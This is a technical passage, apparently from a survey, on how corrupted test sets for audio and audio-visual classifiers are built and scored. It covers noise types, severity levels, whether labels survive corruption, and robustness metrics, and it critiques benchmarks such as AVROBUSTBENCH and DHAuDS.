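Lossy compression can be added to a test set with real encoders or with an imitation of them. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, passed speech through MP3, Opus (a codec common in internet calls) and four neural codecs, which compress and rebuild sound with a trained network. *AVROBUSTBENCH* imitates compression instead. It cuts the clip into blocks of 1,024 samples, converts each block into frequency components and rounds these to a limited number of steps. It rounds all components alike, whereas a real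 encoder rounds most coarsely where human hearing notices least, so the damage sounds different. The number of steps falls from 2²⁴ at level 1 to 2¹⁶ at level 2 and 4 at level 5. Since a compact disc also uses 2¹⁶ steps per sample, the first two levels probably change almost nothing.

Filters remove part of the frequency range. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) kept only 300 to 3,400 Hz, the band of a traditional telephone line, in their paper on *SNAP-UQ*, a method for estimating uncertainty on very small devices. Lowering the sampling rate has a similar effect, because a recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate. The strongest setting used by Shah and colleagues keeps one sample in eight, which leaves nothing above 1,000 Hz in a recording made at 16,000 samples per second.

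Time stretching changes a sound's duration but not its pitch, and pitch shifting does the reverse. Playing a recording faster changes both. Pitch shifts are usually given in semitones, each of which raises the frequency by about 6%. Li and colleagues stayed within 2 semitones (12%), while Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) went up to 7 (50%) in *DHAuDS*, a group of four benchmarks for sound classifiers, and Shah and colleagues went up to a full octave (100%). With large shifts, a builder has to check whether the label still holds. A slowed word may no longer fit into a one-second recording, so Shao and colleagues only sped up their spoken words.

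Silencing part of a recording imitates dropouts and loose cables. Li and colleagues silenced one randomly placed stretch covering 10% to 50% of the recording. This is mild for their task, detecting fake speech, since the remaining speech is as fake or genuine as the missing part, but it is severe for a classifier that has to recognize a half-second bark in a ten-second clip. If the bark and the gap are both placed at random, a one-second gap covers the whole bark in about 5% of cases and a five-second gap in about 47%.

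### Generated and recorded noise

Gaussian noise, a steady hiss, is free, never repeats and raises no copyright questions. It imitates a poor microphone fairly well but most other sources of noise badly. Traffic noise, for example, is mostly low-frequency, crowd noise covers the same frequencies as the speaker's voice, and both change from moment to moment.

Noises with the same SNR can degrade audio by very different amounts. Shah and colleagues scored their corruptions with two programs that predict how people would rate speech quality, on a combined scale where higher means worse. At the mildest level, Gaussian noise scored 52, while background music and other people's voices each scored 22. Recorded noise from four collections ranged from 22 to 51, so the choice of collection mattered almost as much as the choice between Gaussian noise and recordings. Using another quality measure, Li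 and colleagues similarly found that speech with music at 5 dB still counted as acceptable, but speech with Gaussian or environmental noise at that level did not.

The sampling rate matters too, because white noise, including Gaussian noise, spreads its power evenly up to half that rate. At 16,000 samples per second, half of the noise power lies below 4,000 Hz, where speech has most of its energy. At 44,100, only 18% does. Shao and colleagues use both rates, so their white noise at 5 dB is a different test on city sounds than on spoken words.

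Builders take recorded noise from a few public collections. QUT-NOISE has 20 long recordings, about 818 minutes in total, from cafés, cars, homes, streets and reverberant spaces. DEMAND covers places such as metro trains, kitchens, offices and public squares. Freesound is far more varied, but its users record with all kinds of equipment, and builders have to listen to the files to know what they contain.

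A noise collection can have many hours of audio but little variety. Shao and colleagues count about 480 minutes of DEMAND noise in each of two groups, from six places with 16 recordings per place. But 16 microphones recorded each place at the same time, so the 16 recordings contain nearly the same five minutes of sound, and each group has only about 30 minutes of distinct noise. One of the four benchmarks uses 12-second clips, which leaves 150 separate stretches of noise for 3,591 test clips.

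### Why one noise recording is a weak test

The weakest design mixes the same noise recording into every clip. If a builder mixes one rain recording into 14,046 clips, the sampling error of an accuracy near 50% is only about 0.4 percentage points, but that figure covers only variation among clips. A different rain recording, with heavier drops or a tin roof, could change the accuracy by much more.

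*AVROBUSTBENCH* instead draws at random from a small pool of recordings: 31 for underwater sound, 15 for snow, 8 each for rain, wind and dripping water, and 5 for frost. This is better, though each frost recording is still used in about 2,800 of the 14,046 clips in its VGGSound version. Reporting accuracy separately for each noise recording would show how much the choice of recording matters, and would require no extra computation.

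Reusing one noise recording is a particular problem for test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model on the unlabelled test data it meets after deployment. If every clip contains the same noise, the model can adapt to that recording, an advantage it would not have on a real street. Shao and colleagues tested this with three models on three of their datasets, comparing train-station noise at a fixed 5 dB with noise from six places at 5 to 7 dB. In all nine comparisons, adaptation raised the score more under the fixed noise. For one model on reef sounds, the score rose by 0.130 with the fixed noise and 0.071 with the varied noise, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

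Shao and colleagues conclude that fixed noise gives overly optimistic results. Their results support this only weakly, because the fixed condition was harder. All nine scores before adaptation were lower there, which left more room to improve. After adaptation, the varied condition had the higher score in six of the nine comparisons. A cleaner experiment would hold the level at 5 dB and change only the number of recordings.

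### What existing audio test sets contain

The name SpeechCommands-C refers to at least two test sets. Both start from Warden's one-second recordings of spoken words and are used in research on models small enough for battery-powered chips. The version in *QUTE* (2024) applies twelve operations from an open-source sound-editing library. Seven are filters, and the others include Gaussian noise, distortion and time stretching. It has no recorded noise or room reverberation.

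Lamaakal and colleagues built theirs around those two. They used rooms with an RT60 from 0.2 seconds upwards, background noise at 0 to 20 dB SNR, time stretching by up to 10%, pitch shifts of up to 2 semitones and limits on the frequency band. The corruptions have five levels, with lower SNR and longer reverberation at the higher ones. Their two descriptions of the set differ on details, such as whether RT60 ends at 0.8 or 1.0 seconds, so anyone who rebuilds it should work from the code. A score on "SpeechCommands-C" is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used.

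The test set by Lamaakal and colleagues also overlaps with their training data. They trained with noise at 5 to 20 dB from the background clips that come with Speech Commands, and the test set mixes in noise from the same clips. They disclose this, following the rules of ImageNet-C, but the resulting accuracy is still a better measure of performance on familiar noise than on new noise. Shah and colleagues were more careful and took their environmental noise only from the test portions of four collections.

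DHAuDS, by Shao and colleagues, covers a wider range of sounds: spoken words, human vocal sounds, the city sounds of UrbanSound8K, and recordings from coral reefs. Its seven corruption categories are white noise, QUT-NOISE, noise from two groups of places in DEMAND (one category each), the noise clips from Speech Commands, time stretching and pitch shifting. Each category has two levels, and the second has wider ranges and usually more types of noise. Each of the 11,005 spoken test words therefore has 14 corrupted versions, which makes 154,070 clips. For city sounds, DHAuDS leaves out three of the noise categories because they contain sounds that the classifier has to recognise.

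Each clip receives only one type of noise, so the noise they describe as mixed is mixed only across the test set. The level they describe as dynamic varies by only 2 dB, from 5 to 7 dB, while the mildest and strongest levels of *AVROBUSTBENCH* are 40 dB apart.

The most useful idea in DHAuDS is to make two copies of every corrupted set, with different random draws. A model adapts on one copy, and the researchers measure its accuracy on the other. Most of the earlier audio adaptation studies that Shao and colleagues list used the same corrupted files for both steps, so a model could score higher by adapting to peculiarities of those files. The two copies are only partly separate, though, because they contain the same underlying words or reef sounds and take their noise from the same recordings. A stricter version would also reserve some noise recordings and source clips for the test copy.

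Speech Robust Bench is the largest of these collections, with 114 scenarios. It tests transcription, so its score counts wrong words instead of wrong classes, but its corruptions can also be used to test classifiers. Shah and colleagues start with clean audiobooks in English and Spanish and with TED talks, then add noise, room acoustics, echo, filters, changes of speed and pitch, and studio effects such as chorus, mostly at four levels. They also include real recordings of dinner parties and meetings, where a simulation would be hard to trust. The main text gives the environmental noise as 10 to 40 dB, but the table of parameters gives it as 0 to 30 dB, a large difference for anyone comparing results. They could not publish the corrupted TED talks because the licence forbids altered copies, and other builders may face the same restriction.

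Detecting deepfake speech calls for different corruptions, because the evidence often lies in faint traces that a listener would not notice. Li and colleagues tested ten detectors on WaveFake, a dataset with about 196 hours of synthetic speech. All ten were at least 94% accurate on clean clips. The researchers then applied 18 types of corruption, made up of three kinds of noise, eight modifications such as pitch shifting and automatic tuning, and seven kinds of compression. They kept only settings at which the speech still sounded acceptable, reasoning that nobody shares unintelligible audio.

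Neural codecs are the most interesting and most doubtful items on this list because they rebuild the waveform with a network, much as the software behind many deepfakes does. A genuine recording passed through one is therefore partly synthetic, so a detector that calls it fake is not clearly wrong.

### No common standard for audio yet

None of these sets is a standard for audio the way ImageNet-C is for photographs. Shao and colleagues list earlier studies of audio adaptation, and nearly every one uses a different noise setup, for example one noise collection at 10 dB, the same collection at 5 dB, or three noises at 3 or 10 dB. They propose DHAuDS as a standard.

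Work from 2026 suggests that the gap remains. *SpurAudio* (2026), which studies classifiers that learn a new sound from a few examples, finds that robustness research on audio mostly compares whole datasets, recording conditions or scenes. These comparisons change the wanted sound and its background together, so they can't show which of the two a model relies on. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026), on detecting videos with forged lip movements, still assembled its own list of 12 audio corruptions. The severity levels in such home-made tests can be unreliable. Accuracy was 86.3% under noise labelled heavy and only 70.4% under noise labelled light, so either the labels are swapped or the levels do not measure difficulty for that detector.

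Part of the reason may be that audio tasks have less in common with each other than image tasks do. Clips last from one second to ten or more, sampling rates differ, and a sound that is noise in one task can be a class in another. For example, adding rain to a recording of a spoken word doesn't change the correct label, but adding it to a clip labeled "no rain" does.

Research on adapting models that use both video and audio has come closer to a standard benchmark. Several 2026 papers use the same two test sets, Kinetics50-C and VGGSound-C, which came with READ, a 2024 adaptation method.

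### Damaging picture and sound together

READ's test sets corrupt either the picture or the sound and leave the other clean. The picture can have any of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and the sound can have Gaussian noise, traffic, a crowd, rain, thunder or wind, each at five levels. Corrupting one stream at a time suits READ's purpose, which was to test whether a model can shift its attention to the stream that still works. Which stream still works also matters, because according to *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting* (2026), recognition depends mainly on the picture for the 50 action classes of Kinetics50 and mainly on the sound for VGGSound.

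In real conditions, the same cause often corrupts both video and audio. A storm blurs the lens and adds noise to the recording, so the audio is also degraded when a model needs it to make up for poor video. *AVROBUSTBENCH* therefore applies each of its 15 corruption types to both the video and the audio of a clip, at the same severity level from 1 to 5.

| Corruption | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|
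| Gaussian, impulse, shot, speckle | noise of that type | noise of the same name |
| Compression | JPEG | rounded frequency components |
| Snow | falling snow | soft, airy sound |
| Frost | ice on the lens | rough, gritty sound |
| Spatter | liquid on the lens | dripping taps |
| Wind | motion blur | strong gusts |
| Rain | bluish drops | hard rain |
| Underwater | blur, haze, blue-green tint | muffled underwater recordings |
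| Concert | changed brightness | loud music |
| Smoke | grey haze | smoke alarms and sirens |
| Crowd | a shape that hides part of the frame | talking and cheering |
| Interference | random rotation | silenced stretches |

The source clips come from four datasets: 16,742 from AudioSet, 14,046 from VGGSound, 3,111 from 32 Kinetics classes whose actions make characteristic sounds, and 205 long first-person kitchen videos. Models lose considerably more accuracy when both audio and video are corrupted than when only one is.

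Some pairs are more plausible than others. Rain, wind, crowds and diving affect the camera and the microphone together. But frost on a lens makes no gritty noise, and the grain of a dark picture and the hiss of a cheap microphone have different causes, although both are called Gaussian noise. Using the same severity level for both streams is also a simplification, since a phone under an umbrella can record very loud rain while its lens stays dry.

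The audio and video corruptions match only in type and level. Software draws the rain in the frames and picks the rain recording separately, so gusts in the sound do not coincide with gusts in the picture. This hardly matters for most classifiers, but it would matter for a model that checks whether picture and sound fit together in time, as some detectors of forged video do. Such models are also sensitive to time stretching or dropped frames in only one stream, because either puts the two streams out of sync.

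*Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines each of READ's 15 picture corruptions with each of its 6 sound corruptions, which gives 90 pairs, all at the strongest level. The two corruptions in a pair usually have unrelated causes, such as snow in the picture and traffic in the sound, though some of these pairs, including that one, are quite realistic. Comparing pairs that share a cause with shuffled pairs built from the same corruptions would show whether the shared cause itself affects accuracy, or only the presence of corruption in both streams.

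Sometimes an entire stream is missing, for example when a microphone is muted or a camera is covered. *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026) adds this case by removing one or more streams from the original Kinetics50 and VGGSound clips.

Accuracies on Kinetics-2C and Kinetics50-2C are not comparable, though the names are easy to confuse. Kinetics-2C, from *AVROBUSTBENCH*, has 32 classes. *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting* applies the same paired corruptions to the 50 classes of Kinetics50 to make Kinetics50-2C.

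How a picture corruption changes over time makes no difference to the score of a model that uses only one frame per clip. CAV-MAE, the network that many of these adaptation studies start from, takes a single frame of each clip together with the full soundtrack, so flickering snow and steadily falling snow are the same test for it.

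## Setting the severity levels and checking that the label survives

After coding a corruption, the builder must decide how strong to make it at each severity level and how strong it can get before the original label stops being correct. Each research group uses its own judgement to choose the settings for levels 1 to 5, so "severity 3" refers only to one group's settings, not to a point on a measured scale.

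### What the levels stand for

These settings define some of the severity levels in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, in the video sets by Schiappa and colleagues, and in DHAuDS, the audio benchmarks by Shao and colleagues.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AVROBUSTBENCH*, added noise (SNR) | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| *AVROBUSTBENCH*, share of sound silenced | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
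| *AVROBUSTBENCH*, largest rotation | 11° | 17° | 23° | 29° | 35° |
| Schiappa and colleagues, frames shuffled inside segments of | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Schiappa and colleagues, order shuffled of segments of | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| DHAuDS, white noise (SNR) | 6–7 dB | 5–7 dB | none | none | none |
| DHAuDS, recorded noise (SNR) | 5–6 dB | 5–7 dB | none | none | none |
| DHAuDS, change of tempo | 4–6% | 8–12% | none | none | none |
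| DHAuDS, change of pitch (semitones) | 4–5 | 5–7 | none | none | none |

The noise in Shao and colleagues' benchmarks is louder at level 1 than the noise in *AVROBUSTBENCH* at level 4. Level 2 of DHAuDS is meant to be the challenging one, but its recorded noise is slightly quieter on average, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 dB against 5.5 dB at level 1, so any extra difficulty has to come from the larger number of noise types. The two levels were almost equally hard. For the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average score without adaptation fell by only 0.002 to 0.024 from level 1 to level 2, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

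Some levels set a range instead of a value, and the ranges overlap. For its "interference" corruption, *AVROBUSTBENCH* tilts frames by a random angle between −35° and 35° at level 5 and between −11° and 11° at level 1. If all angles are equally likely, 31% of the frames at level 5 have a tilt within the level 1 range.

Shuffling frames within segments does more damage when the segments are longer, because each frame can move further from its place. Shuffling whole segments keeps the frames inside each one in order, so it does more damage when the segments are short. The effect also depends on clip length. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second Kinetics clip has 300 frames, or about five segments of 64, while the median SSv2 clip lasts 4.17 seconds and has only about two. A random shuffle of two segments leaves them in their original order half the time, so level 1 is a milder test on SSv2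 than on Kinetics.

Papers often leave out the settings. Schiappa and colleagues write in their supplement that the standard deviation of their Gaussian noise rises with the severity level, but they give no values and refer readers to the code. In their main paper, Yi and colleagues name the codec modes they used but not the bit rate at each level. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by setting three parameters for damage to a video file instead of a single severity level.

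### Comparisons that levels cannot support

If a level were a unit, different corruptions at level 5 would do roughly similar damage. Lin, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition*, applied 12 corruptions at level 5 to three datasets, using code from Yi and colleagues and from Schiappa and colleagues. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, of TANet, a convolutional video network, before any adaptation:

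| Corruption at level 5 | UCF101 | SSv2 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt noise (white dots) | 7.9 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 17.9 | 14.3 | 28.5 |
| Rain | 81.4 | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| JPEG compression | 83.4 | 25.2 | 60.6 |
| H.265 at a set average bit rate | 81.6 | 14.1 | 13.9 |

On UCF101, accuracy was more than ten times as high under JPEG compression as under salt noise. H.265 compression was one of the mildest corruptions on UCF101 but the most harmful of all 12 on Kinetics, so H.265 at level 5 was not an equivalent test on the two datasets. Differences in the source clips' resolution and earlier compression may explain part of this, and the 400 Kinetics classes probably depend more on fine detail.

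Two benchmarks can apply the same corruption at different strengths to nearly the same data. SlowFast networks lost an average of 21 percentage points of accuracy across five levels of shot noise on the Kinetics benchmark by Schiappa and colleagues, and 36 on the one by Yi and colleagues. The networks and class lists differ somewhat, but differences in how the benchmarks generate the noise probably account for much of the gap.

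A higher score on fog than on noise at level 3 therefore doesn't show that a model copes better with fog, because the builder could reverse the result by choosing thicker fog. The same problem affects the finding in *AVROBUSTBENCH* that models are on average less robust to digital corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, than to human-related ones, such as interference. At level 5, that compares noise as powerful as the clip with a tilt of at most 35° and half the sound missing. Average scores from two benchmarks are not comparable either, even if both cover five levels and share most of their corruption names.

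Severity levels are also a poor way to separate training from testing. Schiappa and colleagues trained networks on clips corrupted at levels 1 to 3 and tested them at levels 4 and 5, with partly different corruption types. This ensures that the test is harder than the training for any one corruption, but not across corruptions. For example, JPEG compression at level 5 may well do less harm than Gaussian noise at level 2.

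Comparing two models on the same corrupted files is still valid, as is following one model through the levels of one corruption. Results from different benchmarks can sometimes be compared in physical units, such as accuracy at 10 dB, if both benchmarks used the same kind of noise and measured signal power the same way.

### Three ways to space the levels

A builder can space the levels by equal steps in a parameter, by human judgement, or by the accuracy that a reference model loses.

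Equal steps are the simplest choice, and *AVROBUSTBENCH* uses them for its noise, silence and rotation. They make sense if equal steps in the parameter do about equal harm. Decibels make this more plausible for sound, because people hear loudness roughly on a logarithmic scale, but each 10 dB step still multiplies the noise power by ten. Accuracy rarely falls evenly. It often stays flat under mild damage, drops steeply, and flattens out again once the model is nearly guessing. In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, a kitchen-action model called TBN lost little accuracy under compression up to level 3 and a great deal beyond it, while the damage from interference nearly stopped growing at the higher levels. Equal steps can therefore produce several levels with nearly the same accuracy.

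To set levels by human judgement, the builder shows people a range of settings and picks the points where they notice the damage, find it annoying, and can barely recognise the content. These levels keep their meaning as models change, and the same sessions show whether the label survives. The method assumes that a corruption disturbs people and models alike, and compression is a clear counterexample. On AudioSet, the audio-visual network CAV-MAE scored 49.9 on clean clips and 13.8 under level 5 compression, its lowest score under any of the 15 corruptions at that level. *AVROBUSTBENCH* nevertheless reports that the compressed frames were clear and the sound audible.

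To space levels by accuracy loss, the builder picks a reference model and a target for each level, such as 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% of its clean accuracy. For each corruption, the builder then adjusts the setting until the reference model hits the target on a set of clips kept apart from the test. Level 3 fog and level 3 noise are then equally hard for the reference model, but the method assumes that this model's weaknesses are typical. If TANet were the reference on UCF101 and the target at level 5 were 50% accuracy, salt noise would have to become much weaker and JPEG compression much stronger, possibly stronger than anything a camera produces. The builder would have to repeat the process for each dataset, and the benchmark could no longer show which corruptions hurt the reference model most, since all of them would be set to hurt it equally.

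Severity levels in physical units are the most useful for a test meant to find a model's weak points, because an engineer can compare them with measurements from a real camera or microphone. Calibrating the levels on a reference model makes more sense when a score averages many corruptions, since otherwise the harshest ones dominate the differences between models. In either case, the builder should publish the settings for every level.

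### The average over levels

Benchmarks usually give the severity levels equal weight, just as they do the corruption types. More generally, if a model has accuracy *A*ₛ at level *s*, its expected accuracy in the field is

$$\bar{A} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s A_s,$$

where *w*ₛ is the share of degraded footage at that level. A plain average sets every share to one fifth, so it assumes that the worst conditions are as common as the mildest.

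An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models have the following accuracies, in per cent:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Equal weights | Mostly mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 76 | 66 | 50 | 28 | 60.0 | 75.2 |
| Model B | 74 | 71 | 65 | 56 | 44 | 62.0 | 70.9 |
| Weight, mostly mild | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | | |

Model B scores higher when the severity levels are weighted equally, mainly because of its 16-point lead at level 5. If half of the degraded footage is at level 1 and none is at level 5, model A scores more than four points higher. With the rest of the footage split as in the table, level 5 would have to make up about 21% of the total for model B to match model A.

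Changing the spacing of the levels has much the same effect as changing the weights. If the noise levels in *AVROBUSTBENCH* were 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB instead of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, the average would depend much more on noisy conditions and would favour models like B. The average also leaves out clean clips. If a system's camera works well 95% of the time, a one-point difference in clean accuracy matters about as much as a 19-point difference on degraded clips.

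### Testing only the strongest level

Running a model on every level is expensive, so some researchers test only level 5. Lin, Mirza and colleagues did this for all 12 corruptions, on the grounds that earlier analyses had found an approximately linear relation between severity level and the loss of accuracy. If the relation were exactly linear, a model with clean accuracy *A*₀ that loses *D* points at level 5 would have

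$$A_s = A_0 - \frac{s}{5}\,D$$

at level *s*, and its average over the five levels would be *A*₀ − 0.6*D*. The clean accuracy and the level 5 result would then be enough to work out the rest.

Even then, the ranking at level 5 may not hold at other levels. Suppose model C has a clean accuracy of 80% and loses 40 points by level 5, while model D starts at 76% and loses 30. Model D leads at level 5, by 46% to 40%. If each model's accuracy falls by equal amounts at each level, the two tie at level 2 and model C leads at level 1. A paper that tests only level 5 should therefore also report clean accuracy.

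The relation between severity and accuracy is also not always linear, as *AVROBUSTBENCH* found for compression and interference. At the strongest level, some models are close to guessing, which makes them hard to tell apart. When accuracy is already down to 7.9%, as under salt noise on UCF101, a weaker model can't do much worse.

Testing at level 5 also affects how large an improvement looks. ViTTA, a test-time adaptation method from Lin, Mirza and colleagues, raised TANet's average accuracy on UCF101 from 51.4% to 78.3%. According to their results for each corruption, 58% of this gain came from four types of pixel noise (Gaussian, impulse, salt, and pepper). Under H.265 compression, the gain was only 3 percentage points. Milder noise would have left less accuracy to recover, so the average gain at level 1 or 2 would probably be much smaller.

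### One noise throughout, or many

Each severity level can apply one setting to every clip or draw from a range of settings and noises. The choice matters most for test-time adaptation. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, adaptation raised scores more under the fixed station noise than under the varied noise, but scores under the fixed noise also started lower. One way to allow for this is to divide each gain by the difference between the starting score and a perfect score of 1. The table gives the scores before and after adaptation, and the gain as a share of that difference.

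| Sounds | Model | Fixed noise | Gap closed | Varied noise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | AMAuT | 0.888 → 0.911 | 20% | 0.902 → 0.917 | 15% |
| Spoken words | HuBERT | 0.955 → 0.964 | 18% | 0.959 → 0.964 | 13% |
| Spoken words | PANNs | 0.812 → 0.855 | 23% | 0.835 → 0.848 | 7% |
| Vocal sounds | AMAuT | 0.768 → 0.880 | 48% | 0.806 → 0.885 | 41% |
| Vocal sounds | HuBERT | 0.707 → 0.917 | 72% | 0.788 → 0.914 | 59% |
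| Vocal sounds | PANNs | 0.871 → 0.902 | 24% | 0.881 → 0.903 | 19% |
| Coral reefs | AMAuT | 0.656 → 0.884 | 66% | 0.749 → 0.878 | 51% |
| Coral reefs | HuBERT | 0.710 → 0.808 | 34% | 0.783 → 0.853 | 32% |
| Coral reefs | PANNs | 0.773 → 0.903 | 57% | 0.836 → 0.907 | 44% |

Adaptation closed more of the gap under fixed noise in all nine cases, although the difference was negligible for HuBERT on reef sounds. The extra room to improve therefore does not fully explain the larger gains, which strengthens the case that testing with a single fixed noise overstates the benefit of adaptation. However, the fixed condition used only station noise, which may simply be easy to adapt to.

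Lin, Mirza and colleagues ran a comparison on video that avoids part of this problem. In one test, all clips in a run had the same corruption, and in the other, each clip had one of the 12 corruptions or none, chosen at random. The two tests were similarly difficult before adaptation, with TANet scoring 51.4% and 55.4% on UCF101. ViTTA improved these scores by an average of 27.0 points in the first test and 11.5 in the second. The gain was also smaller in the second test for the other five combinations of network and dataset, and for a transformer network on Kinetics it fell from 7.4 points to 0.2. Clean clips made up only one thirteenth of the second test, so they can explain little of this. A more likely cause is that ViTTA keeps a running average of the network's internal responses to recent clips and adjusts the network to bring that average closer to the training data. When the corruptions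 are mixed, the average does not describe any of them well.

### When the corruption changes the right answer

If a corruption changes the correct label for a share *q* of the clips but the benchmark keeps the original labels, a model that classifies every clip correctly can score at most 1 − *q*. This also distorts rankings, because it penalises models that classify the altered clips correctly.

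Reversed video is the clearest case. Schiappa and colleagues tested models on clips with skipped frames, played both forwards and backwards, so comparing the two roughly isolates the effect of direction. On Kinetics, the share of clean accuracy that a model kept was the same both ways, to two decimal places, for five of the six models. On SSv2 it differed greatly:

| Model | Share of clean accuracy kept, forwards | Backwards |
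|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| SlowFast | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| X3D | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Timesformer | 0.98 | 0.46 |

Some of this loss comes from labels that no longer fit the reversed clips. A model that labels a reversed opening as a closing is correct but gets no credit. A model that only averages the scores of single frames would give the same answer in both directions and keep all its accuracy. It would look perfectly robust only because it cannot tell opening from closing. Accuracy on reversed clips is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless the builder corrects the labels.

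Reversing a clip turns "opening something" into "closing something" and leaves "holding something" unchanged. Other labels are harder to correct. When someone pushes a cup from left to right, the hand is behind the cup, so the reversed clip looks like someone pulling it from right to left. If the reversed action matches no class on the list, the builder should leave the clip out.

Shuffling frames can also change what a clip appears to show. Schiappa and colleagues found that SlowFast often mistook SSv2 clips with disturbed frame order for "Hitting something with something". They suggest that shuffling breaks up the contact between objects, so they seem to hit each other at random moments. Camera movement can cause the same problem, because SSv2 has classes such as "Approaching something with your camera".

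For audio, the usual problem is that the added noise is a sound the classifier should recognise. *AVROBUSTBENCH* adds rain, wind, sirens, crowds and music to AudioSet clips, and AudioSet has classes for all of these, as well as for white noise. AudioSet clips can have several labels, so a clip of a barking dog with added rain should also be labelled "rain", but the benchmark keeps the old labels.

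This has little effect on the AudioSet score, which is an average over 527 classes, so one class can change it by at most 0.19 points. Even if added rain ruined the results for five rain-related classes, the average would fall by less than one point, far less than the 21.6 points that CAV-MAE lost under the rain corruption at level 5.

The effect may be much larger on VGGSound, where each clip has one label and the model must choose one class. If a siren as powerful as the dog's barking covers the clip and the model answers "siren", the clip counts as an error. This is fairer to a model that also receives the video. VGGSound's labels refer to sounds with a visible source, so a model that sees the dog can work out that the bark is the intended answer. A model that only hears the clip can't know which sound the label means.

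### Screening, human checks and an upper limit

Screening for overlap between classes and noises starts with comparing the two lists. Shao and colleagues did this for UrbanSound8K and dropped street, car and station noise. They kept white noise, although it resembles the steady hum of the dataset's air-conditioner class. For their dataset of human vocal sounds, which includes laughter and coughing, they kept noise recorded in a café and a restaurant, where people are likely to laugh and cough.

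A noise recording can contain sounds that its name doesn't cover, so the builder should also listen to each recording, or at least run a trained classifier on the noise alone and check which classes it predicts. After the test, it helps to count how many of the wrong answers are the added sound. If a third of a model's errors in the siren test are "siren", the test is partly measuring which of two sounds the model tends to label. The builder can then replace the recording, remove the affected classes from that corruption's score or, if clips can have several labels, add the new label.

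Checking that the original content is still recognisable requires human viewers or listeners, because screening does not show this. *AVROBUSTBENCH* tested it with 30 volunteers, using 30 challenging VGGSound clips picked by hand, all at level 5. Each volunteer was asked to choose the right label from 20 plausible ones. Average accuracy was about 89%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The volunteers found the digital corruptions slightly harder than the others and the human-related ones very easy.

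This is good evidence that people can still recognise most clips at level 5 when they have both picture and sound. It is weaker evidence for any particular corruption, since 30 clips across 15 corruptions average two each. The volunteers did not label the clean versions, so it is unclear how many errors came from the corruption and how many from confusing labels. The test also doesn't show whether the sound alone is still recognisable, which is what an audio classifier needs. The 89% is not comparable with CAV-MAE's 35.5% at the same level, because the network had to choose among 309 classes.

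Thirty volunteers with 30 clips each gave 900 answers. Three people per clip would have been enough, so 900 answers could have covered 300 clips, or 20 for each corruption, at 20 to 30 seconds per answer. Different volunteers should label the clean versions of the same clips, because people recognise a damaged clip more easily after seeing the clean one. The choices should include "cannot tell". Twenty clips per corruption is a small sample. Even if the volunteers recognise all 20, the label could fail in up to 14% of clips at the 95% confidence level. But 20 clips are enough to find corruptions that destroy the label in a large share of clips. If level 5 passes, the milder levels of the same corruption rarely need a separate check.

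People's results can set the upper limit of the scale. For example, the builder might let people's accuracy at level 5 fall at most ten points below their accuracy on clean clips. If listeners stay within that limit at 10 dB but not at 0 dB, level 5 should be near 10 dB for that noise, and the other levels should be milder. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot recognise some of the frames in their clips with bit errors and packet loss. For video, though, the test should use whole clips, since one intact second may be enough to identify the action.

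Severity limits cannot be based on human recognition for every task. In deepfake detection, listeners often cannot tell a real voice from a synthetic one even on clean recordings, so their answers cannot show whether a corruption has removed the evidence that distinguishes the two.

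## Scoring a model under corruption

Testing a model on a corrupted test set gives an accuracy for each corruption at each severity level, for a total of 60 or 90 numbers on the main video benchmarks. Most papers condense these into one or two scores. The common scores measure different things, and some can rank a nearly useless model above a good one.

### Average accuracy, points lost and share kept

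Let *A*_clean be a model's clean accuracy in per cent and *A*_{c,s} its accuracy under corruption *c* at severity level *s*. With *C* corruption types and *S* levels, the mean performance under corruption (mPC) is

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{s=1}^{S} A_{c,s}.$$

The relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

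The scores mPC and rPC come from *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which tested systems that locate objects in photographs. Participants had to submit both, along with clean performance, but the organisers ranked models by mPC alone. Yi and colleagues adopted both scores for video.

Schiappa and colleagues instead compute two scores for each corruption and level. Absolute robustness depends on the percentage points lost, and relative robustness on the share of clean accuracy lost:

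$$a_{c,s} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{c,s}}{100}, \qquad r_{c,s} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has an absolute robustness of 0.80 and a relative robustness of 0.75. Because *A*_clean is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum when relative robustness is averaged over all corruptions and levels:

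$$\frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c,s}\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{1}{A_{\text{clean}}}\cdot\frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c,s}A_{c,s} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{A_{\text{clean}}} = \mathrm{rPC}.$$

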